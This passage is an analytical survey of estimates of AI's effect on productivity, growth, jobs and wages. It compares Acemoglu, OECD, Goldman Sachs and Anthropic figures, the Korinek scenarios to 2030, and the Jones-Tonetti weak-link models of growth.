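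*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a later study by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, assumes that AI saves 30 percent on an affected task. It also assumes that 50 to 80 percent of tasks are exposed in fields such as finance and software, compared with 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction, and that 30 to 60 percent of US firms will use AI in their core work by 2034. The economists apply the 30 percent saving to equipment and office space as well as wages, since a worker who finishes early also frees the desk and the computer. They therefore do not multiply by labour's share of cost, as Acemoglu does, and this choice alone makes the result almost twice as large.

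Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would raise annual growth in output per worker by nearly 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying by a labour share of 60 percent gives about 0.9 points of total factor productivity (TFP) growth. In that report, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that AI could automate a quarter of US work, ranging from 46 percent in office support to 6 percent in construction. They also counted gains from displaced workers finding new jobs. If all the gain came from the automatable quarter, AI would have to save about 55 percent of the time spent on that work in every firm.

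| Estimate | Added TFP growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, with hard tasks | 0.05 |
| Acemoglu, main calculation | 0.07 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 |
| Hatzius and colleagues, converted | about 0.9 |

The 2023 forecast gave no date for wide adoption. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* supplied dates. It still assumed that AI could automate about a quarter of work, but it estimated a boost to US growth of only 0.4 percentage points by 2034.

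### Recomputing the gain with measurements from 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used records of real use instead of experiments. Its researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80 percent. If every US firm adopted such systems over ten years, output per worker would grow an extra 1.8 percent a year and TFP an extra 1.1 percent.

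About half of that result comes from a technical choice. The researchers measured savings in logarithms, so cutting a task's time by 80 percent counts as ln(5), or 1.61, twice the 0.8 that Acemoglu's method would use. At that rate, growth of 1.8 percent a year implies that Claude speeds up tasks accounting for only about 11 percent of US wages (0.178/1.61). The logarithmic version is correct only when σ equals 1. With σ at 0.5, the exact formula gives about 1.3 percent a year from the same inputs.

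The 80 percent figure is also doubtful. It leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work afterwards, and people choose tasks they expect Claude to do well. Randomised trials have mostly found savings of 14 to 56 percent, and one trial on complete software features found none. In January 2026, Anthropic partly corrected its estimate by multiplying each task's time saving by Claude's success rate on that task. This lowered the estimated gain in output per worker to 1.2 percentage points a year for conversations in its chat application and 1.0 for use through other companies' software, equivalent to 0.7 and 0.6 points of TFP respectively.

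Of Acemoglu's inputs, the 23 percent for profitable use has aged worst. The OECD's range for adoption, which draws on official business surveys, has a midpoint of 45 percent. For the labour saving, Anthropic's 80 percent times a success rate of about two thirds gives 54 percent. With his other two inputs unchanged, the calculation becomes:

0.20 × 0.45 × 0.54 × 0.535 = 0.026

The gain is 2.6 percent over ten years, or 0.26 points a year, which is four times Acemoglu's figure. With the OECD's figure of 30 percent for the saving, the ten-year gain is 1.4 percent.

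The 20 percent figure for affected work is probably out of date too, since it reflects what people in 2023 expected of software built on language models, but no equally direct measurement has replaced it. By January 2026, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of occupations, up from 36 percent in an earlier count. This shows how widely AI use has spread, but not how much of the economy's spending it affects. If the true share is 40 percent, the ten-year gain doubles to 5.2 percent, close to Aghion and Bunel's result.

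Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up less well than his caution about savings. "Diagnose" is on his list of hard tasks, yet Claude has a high success rate on the two tasks that take up most of a radiologist's time, interpreting images and writing reports. But the estimated saving on checking diagnostic images was only 20 percent, because experts already do it quickly. In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected AI to raise TFP by about 0.55 percent over ten years (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). An estimate that low now requires assuming that both adoption and savings are low.

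### New products, faster research and harmful uses

The formula multiplies savings by present spending, so it leaves out products that do not exist yet, however valuable they turn out to be. It also misses gains from reorganising work. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with every machine lined up along one turning shaft. Productivity rose only about thirty years after the invention, once small motors let owners place each machine where it was most useful.

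Past technologies give a rough idea of how much new products and reorganisation matter, because their measured effects include both. Aghion and Bunel calculate that AI would add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched computers and the internet in the United States around 2000. Both figures are above their task-based estimate of 0.68 points, but using them means assuming that AI is comparable to those technologies. The economist Jonathan Haskel bases his estimate on trends in investment in software, data and research. His central estimate is up to 1 point a year for US output per worker, according to the abstract of his talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute.

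Acemoglu leaves out faster scientific research because he thinks large advances are unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that the result would be misleading if large gains arrived in years 10 to 15. The objection is fair if readers take the ten-year figure as an estimate of AI's total effect. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out, but they explain that it matters because a faster flow of ideas could raise the growth rate permanently, whereas cheaper production raises output once.

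Some omissions make the estimates too high. One is the slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor stress, which research cited by Acemoglu suggests lasted at least 20 years for earlier digital technology. AI can also increase GDP while making people worse off. Acemoglu illustrates this with an experiment in which college students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while others used them, but would also pay $19 a month for everyone they knew, including themselves, to leave. Each $53 of revenue therefore comes with a $19 loss to users. If AI created manipulative products and cyberattacks worth 2 percent of GDP, measured output would rise by 2 percent while welfare fell by about 0.7 percent (0.02 × 19/53). Acemoglu calls this calculation very speculative, but the general point is sound because GDP counts spending on online manipulation and on defence against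 hackers like any other spending.

### How large the gain can be without AGI

An optimistic forecast using only published inputs would combine Aghion and Bunel's estimate that AI affects 60 percent of work, the OECD's fastest adoption scenario (60 percent), and a saving of 54 percent. TFP would then rise by 11 percent over ten years (0.60 × 0.60 × 0.54 × 0.57), or about 1.1 points a year. Korinek and colleagues use the same theorem, and their extreme scenario adds 2.1 points a year up to 2030, by the MIT Stone Center's conversion.

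In a more extreme case, AI cannot do physical work but can do the work behind 60 percent of wages, which is close to the share of Americans in cognitive occupations. Suppose every firm adopts it within ten years and it saves 80 percent of the labour cost of that work. The simple product gives a TFP gain of 27 percent, but that rule does not work for savings this large. The exact formula, with σ at 0.5, gives 52 percent, or 4.3 points a year. Once investment had caught up, output would be about twice what it would have been without AI. If the economy would otherwise have grown 2 percent a year, it would grow about 9 percent a year for ten years and then return to about 2 percent.

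Such AI would still fall short of AGI. But no one has yet measured savings of 80 percent across cognitive work, and adoption by every firm within ten years would be much faster than in the OECD's fastest scenario.

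## Estimating job losses and wage changes from AI that falls short of AGI

Multiplying spending shares by cost savings gives the productivity gain, but doesn't show who receives it or how many people lose their jobs. To estimate those, an economist also has to model wages, the supply of capital and how workers search for new jobs. Korinek and colleagues do this for the US economy up to 2030 in their September 2026 paper.

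The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, and one of the paper's inputs comes from records of how people use Anthropic's models. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic economist Peter McCrory, one of the paper's five authors, saw no sign yet of disruption to jobs, while the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected it to come fast. Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

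### The five numbers that describe AI

The model sorts workers into two groups: the 62 percent in cognitive occupations and everyone else. AI affects only cognitive work.

A scenario has five inputs. The first two are the share of the economy's work that AI could affect, weighted by wages, and the fraction of that work for which people actually use AI. Multiplying them gives the share of all work that AI does or helps with. The third is the gain from each use of AI, which the paper measures in logarithms, so a gain of 0.45 means that the cost falls by 36 percent (1 − e^−0.45). The fourth is the automated share, the fraction of AI's work that it does outright instead of helping a person. The fifth is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates.

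| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of it for which people use AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work involving AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain each time, in logarithms | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The same gain as a fall in cost | 26% to 36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
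| Automated share | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | as in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The starting value of 14 percent reflects the share of working time spent on tasks for which people make significant use of Claude, with assistance counted as half. The starting value of 10 percent is a judgement by Korinek and colleagues. A Census Bureau survey from late 2025 found that 18 percent of firms used AI, but they chose a lower figure because those firms use it for few of their tasks.

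The 2030 values are assumptions. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of all work has to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told NPR (2026) for its report on the model that he expects AI to improve very fast but to spread more slowly than people think.

Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that 60 percent of American jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, then fell to about half as many between 1987 and 2017. The modest scenario continues the recent rate. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new work for people, which did not happen in either period.

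### Working through the substantial scenario

The productivity gain comes from the same theorem as the estimates in the previous section:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, and the other numbers are how much work AI can affect, how widely it is used for that work, and the gain from using it. Total factor productivity rises by about 3 percent, whether AI automates the work or only assists with it.

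That gain has to go to someone, and the model has only two kinds of recipient, so:

0.6 × rise in the wage + 0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital = TFP gain

The rental price is what a firm pays to use a machine for a year. If that price stayed the same, the whole 3.2-point gain would go to workers and raise the average wage by 5.4 percent (0.032/0.6). But automation makes firms want more machines, and the economy cannot supply them at once. In the substantial scenario, the rental price rises by about 4.5 percent, which absorbs 1.8 points of the gain. The remaining 1.4 points raise the average wage by about 2.4 percent. The full simulation, which drops the approximations and adds unemployment, gives 2.1 percent.

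Labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to about 56 percent, a drop of roughly 6 percent of its starting value, as the net result of three effects. First, AI automates three quarters of the 12 percent of work it affects, and new tasks replace a quarter of what is lost, so people lose a net 6.75 percent of their tasks (0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75). Second, the tasks people keep become relatively expensive, but firms go on buying them because tasks are complements, which raises labour's share by about 2 percent. Third, capital becomes more expensive, and firms cannot easily do without it either, which lowers labour's share by another 1.5 percent.

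GDP ends up 8.3 percent higher, far more than the 3 percent gain in TFP. Most of the difference comes from investment, which makes the capital stock 13.8 percent larger than without AI. The extra capital adds a little over 5 points to output, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. The usual rule, that output rises by about 1.7 times the TFP gain, would give only 5 percent. That rule assumes a constant capital share, whereas automation expands the work that capital does.

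The estimates depend heavily on how many new tasks AI creates. Solving the paper's equations for the substantial scenario at full employment gives an average wage gain of only 0.5 percent if AI creates no new tasks and about 5 percent if it creates one for every task it automates. The output gain falls from 11 percent in the first case to 3 percent in the second. This fall is partly an artefact of the model, in which new tasks employ people and reduce the need for machines but add no value of their own. In reality, people pay for new kinds of work because they want the results, so the model probably understates what new tasks contribute to output.

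### How lost tasks become unemployment

When cognitive work gets cheaper, demand for other work rises. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to the model, gives the example of faster design and permitting, which lets builders start more projects. Some cognitive workers therefore have to become electricians or nurses, a shift that happens slowly in the model.

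Pay in cognitive occupations adjusts gradually, each year closing half the gap between its current level and the level at which everyone attached to those occupations would have work. Until it gets there, firms have more cognitive workers than they want. They first leave posts empty when people quit, then lay off any remaining surplus workers. Each month, employers in growing occupations advertise only part of the extra jobs they need: a tenth in the modest scenario, a quarter in the substantial one and half in the extreme one.

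Laid-off workers also have trouble changing occupation. Between 2010 and 2019, only one in seven unemployed Americans who found a job switched between cognitive and other work. From this, Korinek and colleagues infer that searching outside one's own group is 17 percent as effective as searching within it. They use that figure in the modest scenario but lower it to 8 and 4 percent in the others because switching rates vary widely by occupation. Of the sales and office workers who found a new job, 28 percent left cognitive work, compared with 10 percent of managers and professionals. If many people were searching at once, they would presumably have even less success.

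In the substantial scenario, about 2.5 of every 100 American workers lose jobs in cognitive work by 2030. By then, 1.8 of them have found jobs in other occupations and 0.7 are still looking.

### The three scenarios in 2030

The table shows each scenario at the start of 2030. Percentages for GDP, TFP and wages are relative to an economy without AI.

| Outcome in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
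|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP | 0 | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Average wage | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
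| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |

The substantial scenario would already be unusual. US growth during the dot-com boom peaked at 4.7 percent, in 1999. In the scenario, labour's share would fall almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980, but unemployment would stay within its normal range.

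In the extreme scenario, output is a third larger, but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Their share of income is 45 percent, and 45 percent of 1.32 times the output is about 60 percent of output without AI. Owners of capital receive the entire gain. Nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones by 2030, according to NPR. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, above the peak annual rate of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. Electricians, nurses' aides and builders do very well because their work becomes scarce relative to everything else.

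Other economists expect much less unemployment. Money and Banking, an economics blog, points out that the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed forecast almost the same unemployment rate however fast AI improves. Those economists instead expected people to leave the workforce over decades. Korinek and colleagues assume that everyone who loses a job in their model keeps looking for another. In practice, some of the people counted in the 11.9 percent would retire early or stop looking for work, and official statistics would no longer count them as unemployed.

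### Why average wages can fall when output rises

Automation can reduce the average wage even though it makes the economy more productive. Tawil describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant. If each employee costs $40,000 a year and the kiosks cost $110,000, the shop saves $10,000, but its wage bill falls by $120,000 because $110,000 now goes to the owner of the kiosks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of automation "so-so automation."

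When AI takes over a task across the economy, the task's whole wage bill moves to capital, however small the saving. If machines are easy to build, this doesn't harm workers on average, because the rental price of capital doesn't change and the saving must go to wages. If machines are scarce, their owners can charge more, and wages fall once the extra payments to owners exceed the total saving.

The elasticity of capital supply measures how easily the economy adds machines. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3, meaning that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price. They also tried other values:

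| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Substantial: average wage | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Extreme: GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Extreme: average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Extreme: labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

Anthropic writes in its guide that average wages rise in all three scenarios, but this is true only if capital is plentiful enough. By the paper's equations, the average wage stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.7 in the substantial scenario and 2.1 in the extreme one.

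Nobody has measured how strongly capital would respond to returns in an AI boom. The paper uses a value of 3, half of Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's estimate of how wealth responds to returns over decades. That value is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would suggest. Korinek and colleagues defend it by arguing that investors worldwide finance computing equipment, which firms can install within a year or two.

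A rough check suggests that an elasticity of 3 is too high for the extreme scenario, which requires a capital stock 56 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. Capital in the model is worth 3.5 years of output, and GDP without AI would be $33.6 trillion in 2030, according to a chart in Brown (2026), *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. The extra capital would therefore cost about $65 trillion, nearly two years of GDP, and the country would have to build most of it after 2027. By comparison, five of the largest technology companies spent a total of about $450 billion on capital in 2025. Even with an elasticity of 1, the extra capital would cost $39 trillion. Falling computing prices might reduce these costs, but the model treats all capital as a single good, so it can't be used to estimate by how much. Korinek and colleagues also say that a planned version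 of the model, which links the return on capital to economic growth, could raise that return substantially. The 9.7 percent rise in the average wage is therefore one of the paper's least reliable estimates.

Workers do worst when AI is mediocre and capital is scarce. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues keep the reach, use and gain of the substantial scenario, but set the elasticity at 1 and assume that AI automates 90 percent of the work it touches, creates no new tasks and leaves workers with job prospects as poor as in the extreme scenario. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, while total labour income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP, or about 7 percent of what workers would otherwise have earned. Fully compensating cognitive workers for their lost income would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario.

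This case does not require capital to be very scarce. With the same AI, the average wage neither rises nor falls at an elasticity of about 3.3. The paper's standard value is only slightly lower, so even under its own assumption about capital, such AI would leave the average wage roughly unchanged.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

The scenarios also assume a speed at which pay adjusts in cognitive occupations. Wages rarely fall outright for people who keep their jobs, which suggests slow adjustment, but new hires' wages follow productivity closely, which suggests fast adjustment. Korinek and colleagues chose a middle value, in which half the gap remains after a year, and tested other values in the extreme scenario.

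| Part of the pay gap left after a year | None | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage in cognitive occupations | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Average wage of people in work | +1.6% | +9.7% | +11.1% | +11.9% |
| GDP | +36.6% | +32.4% | +30.5% | +29.2% |

If pay adjusts immediately, almost everyone keeps a job, but cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. If pay hardly moves, almost a quarter of cognitive workers are out of work, while the rest lose no pay. A forecast of low unemployment is therefore not reassuring if it depends on a large fall in pay.

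The average wage is a poor measure of how workers fare here. It covers only people with jobs, so it is higher in the columns where more people have lost theirs.

The model also overstates how well people do when they change occupation. All workers start on the same wage, and anyone who moves immediately earns the new group's wage. In the extreme scenario, an accountant who retrains as an electrician would make 51 percent more than the accountants who stayed (1.336/0.885 = 1.51). In studies of real layoffs, people who lose their jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less in their next one, and those who switch occupation lose the most.

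### What the public's expectations imply

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They predicted how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new occupation. The researchers then ran each person's answers through the model.

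The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, very close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

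The survey had no question about growth, although NPR reported that the average respondent "projects" a significant boost to it. The growth figures came from the model, which used the substantial scenario's values for inputs the survey didn't cover: new tasks, capital supply and wage adjustment. The result also depends on the list of tasks. Based on that list, AI would be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, but cognitive workers asked about their own jobs gave a median estimate of 27 percent of their working hours. With the lower figure, AI could affect about 17 percent of all work, less than in the modest scenario.

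### Criticism of the model and Anthropic's reply

The model changed before publication in response to two objections from the outside reviewers. Several said that AI could raise the return to capital, and several said that pay in exposed occupations could diverge from pay elsewhere. Both effects are now central to the results.

Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, an objection that Anthropic lists as unresolved. These occupations have to shrink in the model because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If AI helps a lawyer do each review with 10 percent less work, clients buy only about 5 percent more reviews, and some lawyers have to leave. With an elasticity above 1, clients would buy so many more reviews that the profession would grow. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, so the objection is serious for work that AI assists with.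 It is weaker in the extreme scenario, where AI does 90 percent of its work without people.

Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one reviewer argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic agrees that many of these points are limitations of the tool, which it calls a first version, and plans to address many of them later.

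Journalists focused on demand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, objects that the model calculates what the economy can produce but not whether anyone can afford to buy it. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, explains how demand could fall short. Workers spend most of any extra income, while owners of capital spend less of it because they already have much of what they want. Moving income from workers to owners could therefore reduce total spending enough to shrink the economy.

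In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht disputes a different scenario of mass layoffs, but his point applies here too. When AI makes services cheaper, customers have money left over to spend on other things. The enormous investment in the extreme scenario could also make up for lost spending. A slump is most likely if layoffs come first and investment falls, for instance because investors lose confidence in AI. The model cannot produce that sequence, so its unemployment figures could be too low.

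Nolan also reports that Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade.

### Whether these effects require AGI

Even in the extreme scenario, where AI could affect about 80 percent of cognitive work, the AI falls well short of AGI. Growth, jobs and income shares still change drastically, so none of these changes requires AGI in the model.

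How much this proves depends on whether the inputs could occur without AGI. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios. According to Anthropic's guide, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The model does not include that process, and the researchers assume its results when they set the gain at 0.80. AI that could redesign itself and do most office work might soon become AGI, so the extreme scenario may describe an economy on its way to AGI.

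The substantial scenario is better evidence because it assumes much less: AI is used for about a fifth of cognitive work, at a saving of 36 percent. The effect on income is even clearer with mediocre AI. Growth speeds up only if the savings are large, but for income to shift away from workers, machines need only take over many tasks, and workers lose more when the savings are small.

The model leaves out capable robots, which would raise growth further but also compete for the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into, so the 34 percent pay rise in those jobs might disappear. Faster research would also raise growth, but in the model it adds almost nothing by 2030 because research receives a fixed share of GDP whatever AI can do. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas ends up only 0.6 percent larger. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound.

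Growth of 15.4 percent could not last in this model, because AI would run out of cognitive work to take over. If AI eventually did or assisted with all of that work, with the same productivity gain and automated share as in the extreme scenario, output would be about 2.3 times its level without AI, according to the paper's equations. Growth would then return to about 2 percent a year unless AI became even more productive at the same tasks or began to do physical ones.

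## Allowing for the tasks that AI cannot yet do

Many growth economists expect even very capable AI to speed up growth only slowly, mainly because of weak links, the tasks that hold back output however plentiful everything else becomes. The idea comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed because one of them turned brittle. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of the journal version of Jones's essay, adds land, natural resources and slow-changing organisations to the things that could hold back output.

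### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, the production formula reduces to a simple sum:

1/Y = a₁/y₁ + a₂/y₂ + …

Each task's share of the sum is also its share of total spending. If machines produce an unlimited amount of a task that takes up a share s of spending, its term falls to zero, the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size, and output becomes 1/(1 − s) times as large. Travel times add up in the same way, with each leg of a journey contributing its distance divided by its speed. If a flight takes up half the time of a door-to-door journey, making it instantaneous would only double the traveller's average speed.

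That result assumes that no one changes tasks, but automation frees any people who used to do the automated tasks. Suppose people did all the tasks at first and the freed workers spread out over those that remain. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers, so output rises by the same factor again, to 1/(1 − s)² times its original level. For other values of σ, the exponent on 1/(1 − s) is σ/(1 − σ) if workers stay where they are and 1/(1 − σ) if they move.

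| Share of spending on unlimited tasks | Output if workers stay put, σ = 0.5 | Output if freed workers move, σ = 0.5 | Workers stay put, σ = 0.3 | Freed workers move, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |

Jones and Tonetti calculate that, with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the US only about 2 percent richer, because software accounts for about 2 percent of its GDP. The first formula applies here because computers already do this work and few workers would be freed for other tasks.

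It is less suitable for their other example. They suppose that AI takes over cognitive work worth a third of GDP and does an unlimited amount of it, and find that GDP rises by only 18 percent with σ at 0.3. That calculation leaves all the displaced workers idle. If they moved into the remaining human work, with no extra machines, the same production formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. Jones's journal article has a similar example, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent.

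These limits apply to how rich the economy becomes, not to how quickly it gets there. Quadrupling output adds about 15 percentage points to annual growth if it takes 10 years, but only 3.5 if it takes 40. So weak links slow growth only if automation is also slow, and a forecaster has to estimate the speed of automation separately.

### How quickly machines have taken over tasks since 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate the speed from American history. They split TFP growth into two parts:

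TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

Baseline growth includes people getting better at their tasks and any other source of productivity. The second part is the benefit of using machines, which improve faster than people do. For US private business between 1950 and 2023, the figures are roughly:

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

By this estimate, people got no better at the tasks they still do. This is less surprising given that official statistics have already subtracted the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti argue that a graduate today, without a computer, would probably not be much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

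The baseline figure depends on how fast machines took over tasks. When machines take over some tasks, the same workforce concentrates on fewer, so labour becomes more productive even if nobody works any better. With σ at 0.3, labour's productivity rises by at least 1.43 percent (1/(1 − 0.3)) for each 1 percent of the remaining human tasks that machines take over. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7 percent of those tasks a year, which would raise labour's productivity by 2.4 percent a year. It actually grew by 2.3 percent, which leaves −0.1 percentage points for everything else.

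The words "at least" depend on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks machines take over use, on average, no less labour than the tasks people keep. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while those that are easy for people, such as walking, tend to be hard for machines. If firms had instead automated tasks that needed little labour, the accounting would attribute less growth to automation and more to people.

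The 1.7 percent comes from an AI tool, ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Jones and Tonetti had it list at least 100 tasks that each industry has needed throughout the period, then estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. In these estimates, machines did an average of 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In their January draft, they called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results. The March version shows that if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines need only have improved 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and most of the growth could have come from other sources.

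In the study's best-known result, Jones and Tonetti find that if machines had improved just as fast after 1950 but firms had never used them for new tasks, at least 87 percent of later TFP growth would have disappeared. TFP would have risen by about 12 percent over 73 years, instead of 140 percent. Machines would have become so good at their original third of the tasks that almost no spending would have gone to those tasks, so further improvements would have added almost nothing.

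That estimate is sensitive to σ. It falls to 57 percent with σ at 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with σ at 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without automation. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, so either their value is too high for this exercise or ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation. The January draft had found that essentially all TFP growth would have disappeared without automation, while Balsinde (2026), summarizing a February seminar in *Past Automation and Future AI*, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. These percentages are less convincing than the qualitative result that using machines for more tasks has mattered more than improving them at the same ones.

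### What computers' share of income shows

Jones and Tonetti base their low σ on studies of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole. An analysis of many such studies puts this elasticity at about 0.3, and two recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures should be upper limits for σ, because a firm facing higher wages can also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

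Jones also points to the share of income that goes to owners of computers. In US private business, it rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to about 3 percent, even as chips became far more powerful and more widely used. If computers were good substitutes for other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on them as prices fell. Instead, prices fell so far that computing's share shrank despite the new uses.

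This is good evidence about computers that needed people to operate them, but weaker evidence about AI that can replace the operator. The series also comes from statistics published in 2024, so it misses most of the recent boom in AI investment.

### Two simulations of the future

In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti simulate growth from 2020 onwards. In their model, new ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They run it with two speeds of machine improvement.

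In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private sector, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and then accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so the date only marks when the model stops being usable. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in this simulation reaches 13 percent instead of just under 10, so these numbers are still changing.

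The second simulation also begins with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the rate the United States has achieved. If machines everywhere did not start to improve that quickly until 2027, all its dates would be roughly seven years later.

Jones and Tonetti then vary how automation ends. In one version of their model, machines eventually do every task, and in another, people always do 3 percent of them. Their examples of work likely to stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Growth explodes if machines eventually take over such tasks. If they never do, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

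Whether AI ever becomes AGI determines where growth ends up, but in the first simulation these versions look the same for 75 years. In the second, the difference appears much sooner, because the explosion around 2060 doesn't happen if 3 percent of tasks always require humans.

### What double-digit growth would require

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion without a simulation. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that a textbook growth model can turn this into explosive growth. But they argue that growth above 10 percent a year within 10 to 15 years needs five assumptions to hold together:

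1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting their money to things that still need human work or scarce physical inputs.
3. Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

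The second assumption is the weak-link argument seen from the customer's side. Moll and Imas list several kinds of spending that could make it fail, including services that people want from other people, and "messy jobs". *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) describes a book in which three economists argue that the messiest jobs, rather than the hardest, are the most likely to survive AI. The fourth assumption has a parallel in Jones's warning that weak links delay AI's benefits but could bring its dangers sooner, since damage to one link, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

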